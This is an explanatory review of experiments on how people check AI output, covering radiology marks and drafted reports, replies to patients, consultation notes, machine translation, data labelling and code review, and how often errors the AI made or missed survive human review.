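The AI still helped the trainees find real aneurysms. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that could be due to chance. All nine radiologists read faster with the AI on average, and overall specificity did not change. But Kim and colleagues did not test scans on which the AI had missed an aneurysm, so the test favoured anyone who followed its marks. Many of the radiologists assumed the developer had tuned the software to miss very little, and showed little concern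 about what it might overlook.

Experience protects less well against missed findings. The readers in the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues were specialists, yet they missed almost half of the unmarked cancers that they had found alone. An expert who knows what a harmless loop of artery looks like can reject a mark on it, but that knowledge doesn't help the expert decide where else to look. Other manipulated AI outputs can also mislead senior radiologists. In a reader study described by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, about one in six such cases led them to a biased decision, even with heatmaps meant to explain the AI's output.

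### When the AI's opinion stays on file

Some radiologists may act on an AI's suggestion even when they think it is wrong. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up an artery the AI had marked, even if they doubted that it had an aneurysm. A missed aneurysm would look worse in court if the patient's file showed that software had marked it.

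Bernstein and colleagues showed radiologists chest X-rays with invented AI labels, telling them in one session that the labels would stay in the patient's file and in another that they would be deleted. When the label was a wrong "Abnormal", radiologists ordered needless scans in 86.0% of readings if they expected the label to stay and 80.5% if they did not (P = 0.03). When it was a wrong "Normal", they missed the cancer in 33.0% of readings if they expected the label to stay and 26.7% if they did not, but that difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.13).

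Keeping the labels on file therefore accounts for a small part of their effect. The same radiologists had made far fewer errors of both kinds without AI, so most of the increase in errors remained when they thought nobody would see the label again. Fear of lawsuits may be stronger in a hospital, since no patient could sue over an experiment.

In the last session the radiologists expected the label to stay, and each "Abnormal" label came with a box around the suspicious area. They missed 20.7% of the wrongly labelled cancers instead of 33.0%, even though those cancers had no boxes because their label was "Normal". Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved effort, which left more attention for the unboxed ones. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may have helped. With five radiologists and four such cancers, there were only 20 readings per session,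 so a few changed decisions would be enough to produce the difference.

### Too much trust or too little?

The largest of these experiments appears to contradict the others. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to estimate how likely various abnormalities were from chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes also saw an AI's probabilities. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's, but did not make their estimates more accurate on average.

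Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Their model uses odds, the chance that an abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The radiologists relied far more on their own opinion than on the AI's evidence, which is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. The estimated weights were 0.88 on their own opinion and 0.26 on the AI's evidence. Someone who combined two independent opinions perfectly would give each a weight of 1.

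Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI's evidence should multiply the odds by nine. A radiologist who gave full weight to both their own estimate and the AI's evidence would raise the estimate to 69%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues found, it would rise only to 34%.

The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray. This mistake can push their estimates in the wrong direction. For example, a radiologist might see a faint shadow and put the chance of disease at 60%, while the AI gives 30%. If only 10% of patients have the disease, 30% looks like evidence of disease, and the radiologist becomes more confident. But the AI probably responded to the same shadow and gave it less weight, which is a reason to be less confident. In the experiment, AI predictions between 20% and 60%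 raised the radiologists' estimates where correct reasoning would have lowered them.

These mistakes explain the large differences behind the average. The AI helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and hurt when it was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but hurt those who had confidently, and usually correctly, ruled the abnormality out. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, unless radiologists can get better at combining the AI's opinion with their own.

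A wrong AI suggestion can cause serious harm even when the radiologist gives it little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 60% chance of cancer and recalls any patient above 50%. The AI wrongly presents strong evidence against cancer, which would divide the odds by nine if taken at face value. If the radiologist gives the AI's evidence a weight (b) of 0.26 and their own estimate a weight (d) of 0.88, the estimate falls only to 45%, but that is low enough for them to send the patient home.

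This would count as following the AI in a study that scores only the final decision, but as underweighting the AI in one that measures probabilities. The result also depends on which cases are included. On cases picked because the AI is wrong, any attention to it does harm, so even a sensible reader looks too trusting. Over all cases, the same reader may look too stubborn, because they also resist the AI when it is right. The second readers in the study by Sossavi and colleagues made both kinds of error, keeping 201 false alarms and dismissing 13 correctly marked cancers.

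The form of the advice may explain more of the disagreement. Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists a probability, after 50 practice examples of the AI's output. Bernstein and colleagues showed a single word, which could not convey that the AI was unsure. Dratsch and colleagues showed a grade, after ten correct grades in a row. A radiologist can discount a probability of 55% more easily than the word "Abnormal", though no experiment here compared the two on the same images.

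When the software fails to mark a cancer, the reader has even less to check because there is no claim to inspect. Telling people that the AI has made no prediction does not fully solve this. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found that clinicians left more patients untreated when the AI explicitly withheld a prediction than when they worked without AI.

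## Do doctors catch the errors when AI writes the whole text?

A radiologist who disagrees with a mark that AI has put on an image can ignore it and write the report as usual. If the AI has written the report, the radiologist has to find the wrong sentence and change it, or notice that a sentence is missing and add it. Doctors now check AI drafts of radiology reports, replies to patients and consultation notes. Most researchers have measured how much time these drafts save, and few have put known errors in one to see whether doctors catch them.

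### Radiology reports with planted errors

In an experiment by Acosta and colleagues, about half of the draft reports contained planted errors. The readers, one certified radiologist and two residents, took a median of 435 seconds to report a chest CT scan with a draft and 573 with the standard template. An independent radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors and found an average of 0.27 per report with drafts and 0.38 without.

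These averages come from about 8 errors in 30 reports with drafts and 11 in 29 without. Allowing only for chance, the true error rate with drafts could be anywhere from about 70% lower to 75% higher than without them. Acosta and colleagues conclude that drafts may save time without compromising accuracy, but a study this small can't rule out serious harm. If drafts made no difference, a study would need about 700 reports in each group to have a 50% chance of ruling out a 20% rise in errors.

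The paper also compared the reports that began with faulty drafts against those that began with the template, and found no significant difference. Only about 15 reports began with faulty drafts, and the paper gives no detection rate for the planted errors. Those drafts contained at least 15 planted errors, and the independent radiologist counted only about 8 errors of any origin in the finished reports. If every planted error was clinically significant, the readers must have removed nearly half of them or more. But GPT-4 may have planted some trivial errors, which the radiologist would not have counted.

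The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not the finding was real. This drew readers' attention to false additions but not to omissions, where the draft described an organ as healthy in unhighlighted text.

Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, and one of them co-founded it. Such ties are a reason to repeat the study independently. *For the record* found that studies of AI-written visit notes reported time savings more consistently when they had financial ties to the product than when they did not.

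In another experiment, drafts made radiologists more accurate on average. According to *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, reading time for chest X-rays fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds when radiologists had a preliminary AI report. They also recognised widening of the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, in 90.8% of cases, up from 84.3%. The corresponding author worked for the company that developed the AI.

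A gain like this can hide a large loss on faulty drafts. If the drafts named the widened mediastinum in 90% of the affected patients, and the radiologists agreed in 97% of those, they would need to find only about 35% of the cases the drafts missed to reach 90.8% overall. Without the drafts, they might have found far more of those cases.

### Accepting more drafts unchanged

Radiologists may check drafts differently as they get used to a system. Hong and colleagues (2025) gave five radiologists AI drafts for a public set of 756 chest X-rays. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, the share of drafts they accepted without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2% over the experiment, while reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds.

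If the later X-rays were no easier and the drafts no better, the radiologists had stopped editing about one in eight of the drafts they would have edited at the start. They may have been missing more errors, but they may also have stopped making needless changes, since radiologists often disagree about whether a sentence needs correcting. Hong and colleagues did not plant errors, so we can't tell which happened from the acceptance rate alone. They note that the radiologists' growing comfort did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports.

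Skipping edits explains only part of the time saved. If the reading times are averages, the drafts that needed editing at the start took at most 57 seconds each, and that assumes the radiologists accepted all the others instantly. Accepting another 5.6% of drafts unchanged would then save at most about 3 of the 6.5 seconds. The radiologists must also have become faster at reading or editing, either through practice with the software or because they looked less carefully.

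### Would a colleague notice a shared miss?

In the hospitals that Huang and colleagues studied, radiologists edited the drafts before signing them. Their edits amounted to 31% of the draft's word count for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for a typical X-ray of another body part. Their colleagues rated 800 signed reports and found those written with drafts as accurate as those written without.

The colleagues who gave those ratings may have missed some of the most important errors. A colleague who rates a signed report is also checking a finished text, and may overlook what it leaves out. If both the AI and the radiologist missed a pneumothorax, it is probably hard to see, so the colleague may miss it too.

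If drafts raised the share of reports with a missed finding from 4% to 6%, colleagues who noticed a third of these misses would find about 5 in 400 reports written without drafts and 8 in 400 written with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The raters also gave a report the same accuracy score in only 61% of cases.

Later corrections to signed reports are an even weaker test. Radiologists corrected about 0.14% of reports, with or without drafts. If 3% of reports contained an error, fewer than one error in 20 led to a correction.

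Huang and colleagues also used the AI's text to screen 97,651 X-rays for unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention. The system flagged 24 of the 33 that radiologists had reported. In eight of the other nine, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the AI had written that there was no significant one. So radiologists report some faint abnormalities that an AI leaves out, although many of these radiologists were not using the drafts. A pneumothorax that both the radiologist and the AI missed would not be among the 33.

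### Removing findings and adding them

To find what both AI and radiologists miss, researchers can have radiologists read the same X-rays with and without AI. Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) did this at a hospital in Singapore in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays unaided, then reported the same ones with AI after a four-week break. The software listed suspected findings, and the radiologists accepted or rejected each one. The software then put the accepted findings into a report, which the radiologists could edit.

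The median time per report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For X-rays that the AI classed as normal, it fell to 12 seconds, which leaves little time to look for anything the AI missed. The radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings in 46.7% of cases, but added a finding of their own in only 3.1%.

This could mean that the AI raised many false alarms and missed very little, or that the radiologists readily rejected findings on the AI's list but seldom looked for others. The unaided readings could help distinguish these explanations. If radiologists had reported a nodule when working alone but left it out when the AI failed to flag it, that would suggest the AI's omission had misled them. Sridharan and colleagues set out to study speed and did not report this comparison.

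### Where readers look when the form is already filled in

*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* recorded where eight readers looked while they reported 35 chest X-rays in three ways. They wrote free text, filled in a form that listed every finding as absent until they changed it, or corrected the same form after an AI had filled it in. Four readers were novices (two medical students and two junior residents), and the other four were residents with about three and a half years' experience on average. The table shows how long they looked at each X-ray and how well they agreed with a panel of experts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

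| | Free text | Unfilled form | Form filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices: seconds looking at the X-ray | 28.4 | 16.5 | 8.8 |
| Experienced residents: seconds looking at the X-ray | 8.1 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Novices: agreement with experts | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Experienced residents: agreement with experts | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The novices looked at the image for about half as long when the AI had filled in the form as when it was blank, yet they agreed with the experts more. This is probably because they adopted many of the AI's answers, which were mostly right (the AI alone scored 0.81). The experienced residents looked at the image for about as long with either form.

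The drop from 16.5 to 8.8 seconds was not statistically significant. The readers always used the AI's form last, on X-rays they had already seen twice, so they may have needed less time anyway. The researchers did not plant errors, so the results cannot show whether the novices would have caught a wrong entry. They had also described the AI as a work in progress, and six of the eight readers reported low trust in it. Readers who trusted it more might have looked even less.

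With both forms, readers looked more at the areas the form covered. They paid less attention to the tops of the lungs, where air from a pneumothorax often collects when a patient is upright, and neither form had a place to report a pneumothorax. A draft's layout may therefore affect what a reviewer searches for, even when no AI has filled it in.

Research on AI-written medical reports has grown quickly, but little of it measures missed errors well. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* reviewed 101 studies from a search that ran to mid-May 2026. It rated none of them at low risk of bias and could not combine results for any outcome, because no two studies had measured the same outcome in compatible ways.

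### Replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) produced the best-known figure for missed errors in AI-written text. They gave 20 primary care doctors AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors, and the doctors missed two thirds of these on average. Only one doctor corrected all four, according to PcMED Project.

According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to fix each of the four errors. The errors were therefore about equally hard to catch, and the average is not the result of one unusually hard case.

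Between a third and a half of the missed errors were in drafts that the doctor had changed in some other way, so asking doctors to edit every draft would not ensure that they caught the errors.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use. Someone who misses an error may never learn about it, and then has no reason to trust the drafts less.

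PcMED Project describes no group of doctors who answered the same messages without drafts, so the experiment cannot show how many of the errors the drafts caused. This matters more for some errors than for others. A doctor writing alone would seldom tell a patient that an abnormal blood test was normal, so if a draft makes that mistake and it reaches the patient, the draft is almost certainly the cause. But if a draft fails to tell a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, some doctors writing in a hurry without a draft would have forgotten too. Biro and colleagues' drafts included both factual errors and harmful omissions, so a single detection rate combines errors the drafts probably caused with errors they may not have caused.

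*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth's account of a 2026 study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, includes a real example of an omission. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require a change of diet. Her doctor instead asked whether she could be pregnant. The draft's advice was plausible, so a doctor who checked only whether its statements were true might have sent it.

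In the experiment, 4 of 18 drafts contained errors and the doctors missed about two thirds of them, which would leave errors in about 15% of all replies. By the break-even calculation, the drafts would reduce the total only if the doctors made errors in more than 15% of the replies they wrote alone. But Biro and colleagues chose how many drafts would be faulty, and a real system may produce fewer faulty ones. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues with 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If doctors missed two thirds of those, nearly 5% of replies would still carry that risk.

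Chen and colleagues also had doctors write some replies alone. The doctors' replies were longer and more alike when they had drafts. This suggests that a draft affects what a doctor includes, even after editing. The similarity is an advantage if the draft is right, but many doctors could also repeat the same omission.

Drafts can still improve replies overall. In another experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, Tailor and colleagues compared answers to 21 questions about eye disease. Answers that specialists wrote with GPT-4's help received the highest quality ratings, above those that specialists wrote alone. The specialists also reported spending less time on them.

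### Most drafts go unused

Doctors and nurses ignored most drafts in three live pilots listed by Hu and colleagues, using 12%, 17.5% and 20% of them. In the 17.5% pilot, by Afshar and colleagues, staff used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, however, doctors sent 35% to 45% of faulty drafts unedited, so the experiment may overstate how readily doctors accept drafts at work.

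When doctors use fewer drafts, fewer faulty messages reach patients, but the drafts they do use are not necessarily safer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, and doctors use 200 of the drafts. If the errors don't affect which drafts they choose, 20 of those 200 are faulty. At the miss rate in the experiment, about 13 errors reach patients, compared with 67 if the doctors had used every draft. In both cases, 6.7% of the messages based on drafts contain an error.

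The true rate of missed errors could be lower, because discarding a draft also catches its error. Clinicians in a pilot by Garcia and colleagues gave inaccuracy, tone and irrelevant content as reasons for not using drafts. However, tone would not lead them to discard a well-written draft with a hidden error.

Drafts also save less time in replying to patient messages than in radiology. In a New York University study, clinicians answered about 20 seconds, or 7%, faster with drafts, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a randomised study, found that doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply, and wrote longer messages. One doctor turned a 103-word draft into a 59-word reply. Doctors often kept a draft's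 pleasantries but changed its substance, which suggests that many were checking the content. The study measured time and length, so it cannot show how many errors they missed.

A busy doctor has a reason to leave a mediocre draft alone, because editing takes time. Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the Dartmouth study, says that a doctor who has to change 75% of a message may spend more time on it than if they had written it from scratch. Burdick guesses that drafts offer a substantial benefit only when doctors change less than 30%.

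### Notes of consultations

AI systems also listen to conversations between doctors and patients and write the notes. *For the record* credits human review with reducing the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those figures come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, who did not study notes that AI writes from conversations.

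Zhou and colleagues examined 217 notes that doctors dictated in 2016. The doctors decided what each note should say, and software only turned their speech into text. A professional transcriptionist then corrected the text before the doctor reviewed and signed it.

| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in all notes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
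| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists, whose job was to correct text, removed 91% of the clinically significant errors, and the doctors removed about half of the rest. The detection rate of 88% that the two percentages imply is therefore the combined result of both checks. In the earlier example, in which 20% of drafts and 10% of unaided work contained an error, the doctors' own rate of about 50% would only bring the drafts level with unaided work.

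A doctor checking alone might do better than 50%, because the transcriptionists had already removed the easier errors. But the doctors were reviewing their own words, an advantage they lose with an AI-written note. They often reviewed them late, with a median of 23 hours between a transcript's return and the doctor's signature.

### Why omissions survive in notes

Dictated notes are a poor guide to omissions by a language model, because speech recognition often leaves a broken sentence when it drops a word, and a reader can see that something is missing. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a doctor dictated the name and value of a stroke risk score, and the software wrote only "score". The doctors corrected 24% of the omissions that the transcriptionists had left and 18% of the insertions, so there is no sign that omissions of this kind are harder to catch than insertions.

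A language model that summarises a conversation can leave out a whole subject and still produce a note that reads well. If a patient mentions an allergy to penicillin and the note contains nothing about allergies, no sentence looks wrong, so the doctor has to remember what the patient said to catch the omission.

A radiologist who doubts a draft can look at the X-ray again, but a doctor checking a note may have no record of the conversation. *For the record* reports that products differ in whether they keep the recording and transcript, and favours automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy but leaves the doctor to rely on memory, which the note itself may affect. If the selective retrieval account of anchoring is right, reading the note would remind the doctor of the parts of the conversation that fit it.

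Some omissions begin before the language model writes anything. Patients often answer with "mm-hm" or "uh-uh", and speech recognition software frequently transcribes these sounds incorrectly or leaves them out. If a patient says "mm-hm" when asked about chest pain and the software leaves it out, the note may omit a symptom that the patient confirmed.

An invention in an AI-written note is more likely to be serious than an omission. *For the record* cites research that classed 44% of the inventions as major, but only 16.7% of the omissions. Major omissions could still outnumber major inventions, because the notes left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, while 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were invented, and a transcript is usually much longer than its note. At these rates, a 30-sentence note of a 200-sentence conversation would have about 1.2 major omissions and 0.2 major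 inventions.

Doctors who write their own notes also leave things out. In a comparison of summaries of fictional patient records, AI omitted less than clinicians did but included more irrelevant and invented material. Research on nurses found that 50.5% of the patient problems they discussed aloud were missing from the written record. A doctor could therefore miss most of the omissions in an AI-written note and still sign a more complete record than they would have written alone, but they could also have more invented statements to find.

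## Does the same thing happen with translation, data labels and code?

Experiments on AI-written medical text rarely show how many errors the same doctors would have made without a draft. Researchers have made that comparison more often with translators, data labelers and programmers.

### Correcting machine translations

Translators call correcting machine output "post-editing", and their industry was holding conferences on it by 1981. The translator sees the original text beside the machine's version and changes whatever is wrong.

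In *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, Green, Heer and Manning (2013) compared editing machine translations with translating from scratch. They hired 16 professional translators each for Arabic, French and German to translate 27 English sentences from Wikipedia. Each translator translated a random selection of the sentences from scratch and edited Google Translate's output for the rest. Online raters then saw the original sentence, a reference translation and two of the translators' versions, and chose the better version.

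Post-editing was faster in all three languages, and the edited translations ranked higher. The evidence for better quality was stronger for Arabic and French (P < 0.001) than for German (P < 0.05). But six of the 16 German translators were faster on average when they worked from scratch.

The drafts also influenced the wording. Edited translations were closer to Google's version than unaided ones were, and translators typed less and paused for longer. A translation can resemble the draft because the translator missed its errors or because the draft was well worded.

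The raters only ranked the translations, so the experiment cannot show how many of the machine's errors remained. The raters were not professional translators, and may have preferred a smooth sentence with a slightly wrong meaning to an awkward but accurate one.

Other studies that Green and colleagues review disagree about whether machine drafts improve translation quality. At the software company Autodesk, staff found a lower error rate in edited machine translations than in unaided ones. At Tilde, a language technology company, translators worked faster with machine output, but all made more errors. Tilde was translating into a language with few resources for building machine translation systems, so its drafts may have been worse.

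A more recent study, *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), compared professional translators with specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds translation software, as they edited machine translations of specialised texts. It tallied what happened to each error.

| | NLP specialists | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Machine errors changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
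| Machine errors left alone | 68 | 131 |
| New errors in text that had been right | 33 | 26 |
| Errors in the final text | 131 | 190 |

The specialists detected 72% of the errors and the translators detected 54%. The translators left four errors alone for every one they tried and failed to fix, so their main difficulty was noticing errors or judging them worth changing. The specialists may have done better because they knew the subject.

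Both groups also changed text that was already right. About a quarter of these changes by specialists introduced an error, as did about a third of those by translators. Even so, editing cut total errors by 63% for the specialists and 47% for the translators. Those figures compare the edited text with the raw draft, so they don't show whether either group would have made fewer errors working from scratch.

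### Correcting a parser's labels

A parser is a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. The kind discussed here links each word to the word it depends on and names the relation between them. In "you need help", for example, "help" depends on "need" and is its object. Researchers test parsers against sentences that people have labelled. To save time, those people often correct a parser's output instead of labelling from scratch.

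In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested whether this practice favours the parser. They collected three sets of labels for each of 360 sentences by learners of English. For the first, one person labelled the sentence from scratch and a second corrected the result. For the other two, a third person corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another called RBG. All were students with months of training and practice, and none knew where the labels they were correcting came from.

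The researchers then used each set as an answer key. The table shows the share of words for which each parser's link and relation both matched the key.

| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human labels | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

Turbo and RBG were almost tied on the human key, but each parser was 3 or 4 points ahead on the key made from its own output. Someone using one of those two keys to choose a parser would have picked the one whose output it was made from. Each parser also scored 2 or 3 points higher on its rival's key than on the human one, because the parsers shared some choices that reviewers accepted.

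To approve a word's labels, the reviewers had to delete a symbol beside the word, which the researchers had added to prevent passive approval. The labels still shifted toward the parser's output.

A fifth person judged the labels wherever the three sets differed, again without knowing their source. The human and Turbo keys had different links for 444 words, and the judges preferred the human version for 64% of them. By that standard, the Turbo key was worse by a net of about 124 words, just under 2% of the 6,979. Yet Turbo's own score for these links rose by 4.6 percentage points.

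The score rose by more than the labels worsened because many of the disputed choices were defensible. The judges preferred the human alternative only 52% to 58% of the time when a reviewer had approved a choice that both parsers made, compared with 74% to 85% when only one parser had made it. Accepting a defensible label does little harm to the data, but it can give the parser a higher score than an independent key would.

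The human labels were also drafts that a second person checked, so the experiment compares machine drafts with human drafts, and the human version took more work. Berzak and colleagues note that a 1993 experiment by Marcus and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about quality. In that study, correcting a machine's part-of-speech labels was faster and gave better results than labelling from scratch, but nobody reviewed the labels written from scratch.

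### How a model comes to grade itself

The drift matters because developers use labelled data both to train models and to test them. Suppose a model labels some text, a person corrects the labels, and the developer then scores the model against the corrected version. The score counts only the errors that the reviewer changed, so the model appears more accurate when people check less carefully. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the measured error rate is 20% with a reviewer who catches every error, 10% with one who catches half, and zero with one who approves everything. If developers then train a new model on the labels, it will learn the errors that the reviewer left in.

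Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found a larger effect with language models. They recruited 410 people online to label quotes from community conversations, mostly about COVID-19 and vaccines in New York. Five people read each quote and chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". A label counted if at least three of the five chose it. Some participants worked without AI suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by a language model.

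People working alone chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested, without seeing its suggestions. People who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them, whether or not the screen said that they came from AI. When the answer key came from people who had seen the suggestions instead of people working alone, GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, even though its labels were the same. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of right labels that it finds.

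Having five people vote did not protect the key. A vote removes errors that people make independently, but a shared suggestion pushes everyone the same way. Suppose each person has a 20% chance of choosing a particular wrong label when working alone. At least three of five will choose it 6% of the time. If a suggestion raises each person's chance to 60%, a majority will choose it 68% of the time.

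The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to be about. People working alone applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 of 200 quotes, but with GPT-4's suggestions they applied it to 19. A health department that read the second set would think data mattered much more to people's decisions about vaccines.

The suggestions showed no sign of saving time, although people who saw them also had to answer an extra question about each quote. These people were more confident in their work, but did no better or worse on questions that tested their understanding of the task.

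These results do not show that the labels became less accurate, because many of the quotes had no single right answer. The participants were not experts either, and GPT-4 may sometimes have been right where they were wrong. People working alone do miss things. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a labelling project in which a language model found some clues about speakers that people had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian". The annotators saw the model's answer only after giving their own.

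### Starting from an AI's code review

Programmers usually submit new code as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it joins the main program. AI systems now write much of the code, and they also write reviews for people to start from. These reviews are drafts too, and their omissions are the faults they miss in the code.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers started a third of the reviews from nothing, a third from a ChatGPT review that they could edit, and a third from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers wrote this last kind of review themselves but presented it as automatically generated.

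| | No starting review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Problems of any kind reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken (median) | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |

The differences in time were not statistically significant. ChatGPT's reviews led developers to report more problems, but the extra ones were mostly minor.

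ChatGPT's reviews listed 42% of the planted faults on average. If developers had kept all of those and found half of the rest, their rate when working alone, they would have reported about 71%, but they reported only 50%. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the developers looked mainly at the code ChatGPT had commented on and found few of the faults it had missed.

The drop in the number of different lines fits that explanation, but people who start from the same comments will overlap more even if they search the rest of the code as thoroughly as before. ChatGPT may also have listed the easy faults that developers would have found anyway, leaving ones that are hard for everybody. To settle this, researchers would need to compare how often developers with and without ChatGPT's review found the faults it missed.

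*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes the AI reviews in this experiment as counterproductive, but for the planted faults the result was closer to no difference and rather uncertain. Allowing for chance, the odds of reporting a given fault with ChatGPT's review could have been between half and double the odds without it.

Comments can also direct reviewers to faults they would otherwise overlook. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 85 reviewers, in which seeing existing comments helped people find certain types of bug. But AI comments are often incomplete. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers met this problem more often than any other, and 54% met it at least half the time.

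Studies at companies have found mixed results on whether AI help makes reviewing faster. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut the average review time by 23%. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which review time rose by 5.5% when the AI wrote fixes for problems that reviewers had raised. The reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes as well, and the increase disappeared when the software kept the fixes collapsed. A shorter review could be more efficient or less careful, so review times are weak evidence of how many bugs got through.

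### Checking code that an AI wrote

People learn how a program works by writing it, which may make its faults easier to find later. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked 35 students, academics and professional developers to write one short piece of code alone and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted four faults in each piece and asked the participants to find them. The participants also searched for five faults in code they had never seen.

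| Code | Time to write | Time to check | Planted faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 24 min 41 s | 2 min 3 s | 88.5% |
| Written with AI | 14 min 31 s | 2 min 33 s | 80.0% |
| Never seen before | – | 4 min 8 s | 66.9% |

The chatbot saved about ten minutes of writing and added half a minute of checking, but participants missed about one more fault for every three tasks. They don't appear to have used the saved time to test the AI's code more thoroughly before handing it in, since screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how they tested code written with and without the chatbot. Ten participants, including one who described the process as "tests pass, zap, done", said they had checked the AI's code only superficially.

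People who wrote the code themselves may have a smaller advantage in finding real errors, because memory helps an author notice a line that someone else has altered but not a mistake that was there from the start. Participants said that remembering the original code led them to 59% of the faults they found in their own work and 34% of those they found in the code written with AI.

A reviewer who receives a finished program from an AI is closer to the last row of the table. However, a colleague's code is also unfamiliar, so using an AI makes faults harder to find in this way only if the reviewer would otherwise have written the program themselves.

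Beginners may not understand AI-written code well enough to check it. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners understood such code in only 32.5% of tasks, and less often when it contained a bug. A reader who assumes the code does what it was meant to do will misunderstand it when it is wrong.

Professional developers seem to stay careful when they believe that an AI wrote the code they are reviewing. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 developers as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The developers looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for complex passages, and their eye movements suggested that they read it just as closely. This recalls the radiologists who corrected more errors when they knew whether a first reading came from an AI. But the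 study did not measure how many faults the developers found, so the extra time may not have helped.

Evidence from public software projects is mixed on how much people check AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect greater care or worse code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a person took part in 42% of the recorded reviews of AI-written pull requests and 47% of the recorded reviews of human-written ones. AI systems alone did the rest, although a person may read code without commenting.

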